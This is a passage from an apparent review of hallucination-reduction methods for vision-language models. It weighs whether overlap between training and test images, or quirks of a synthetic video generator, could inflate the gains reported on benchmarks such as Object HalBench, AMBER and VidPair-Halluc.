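Overlap could help OSCAR the most, because its reward relies on COCO's labels. For the 7B model, OSCAR reduced the share of descriptions that mention an absent object by 44% on Object HalBench and 45% on AMBER, so familiarity with COCO probably explains little of that gain. For the 13B model, the reductions were 88% and 74%, so familiarity may have helped somewhat on COCO images.

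Zhao and colleagues chose datasets for their own training runs partly to avoid sharing images with their tests. For video, Quan and colleagues compared the file names of their training and test videos and found no matches. Ding and colleagues do not report comparing PaMi-VDPO's training videos with those in VideoHallucer or EventHallusion.

Synthetic data could create a subtler form of overlap. The VidPair-Halluc paper suggests that PairFlow could also produce training pairs. A model trained on such pairs could learn the video generator's quirks, such as how it draws hands or moves objects, and then do well on VidPair-Halluc without having trained on any of its videos. A test of transfer would then need real footage, or at least footage from a different generator.
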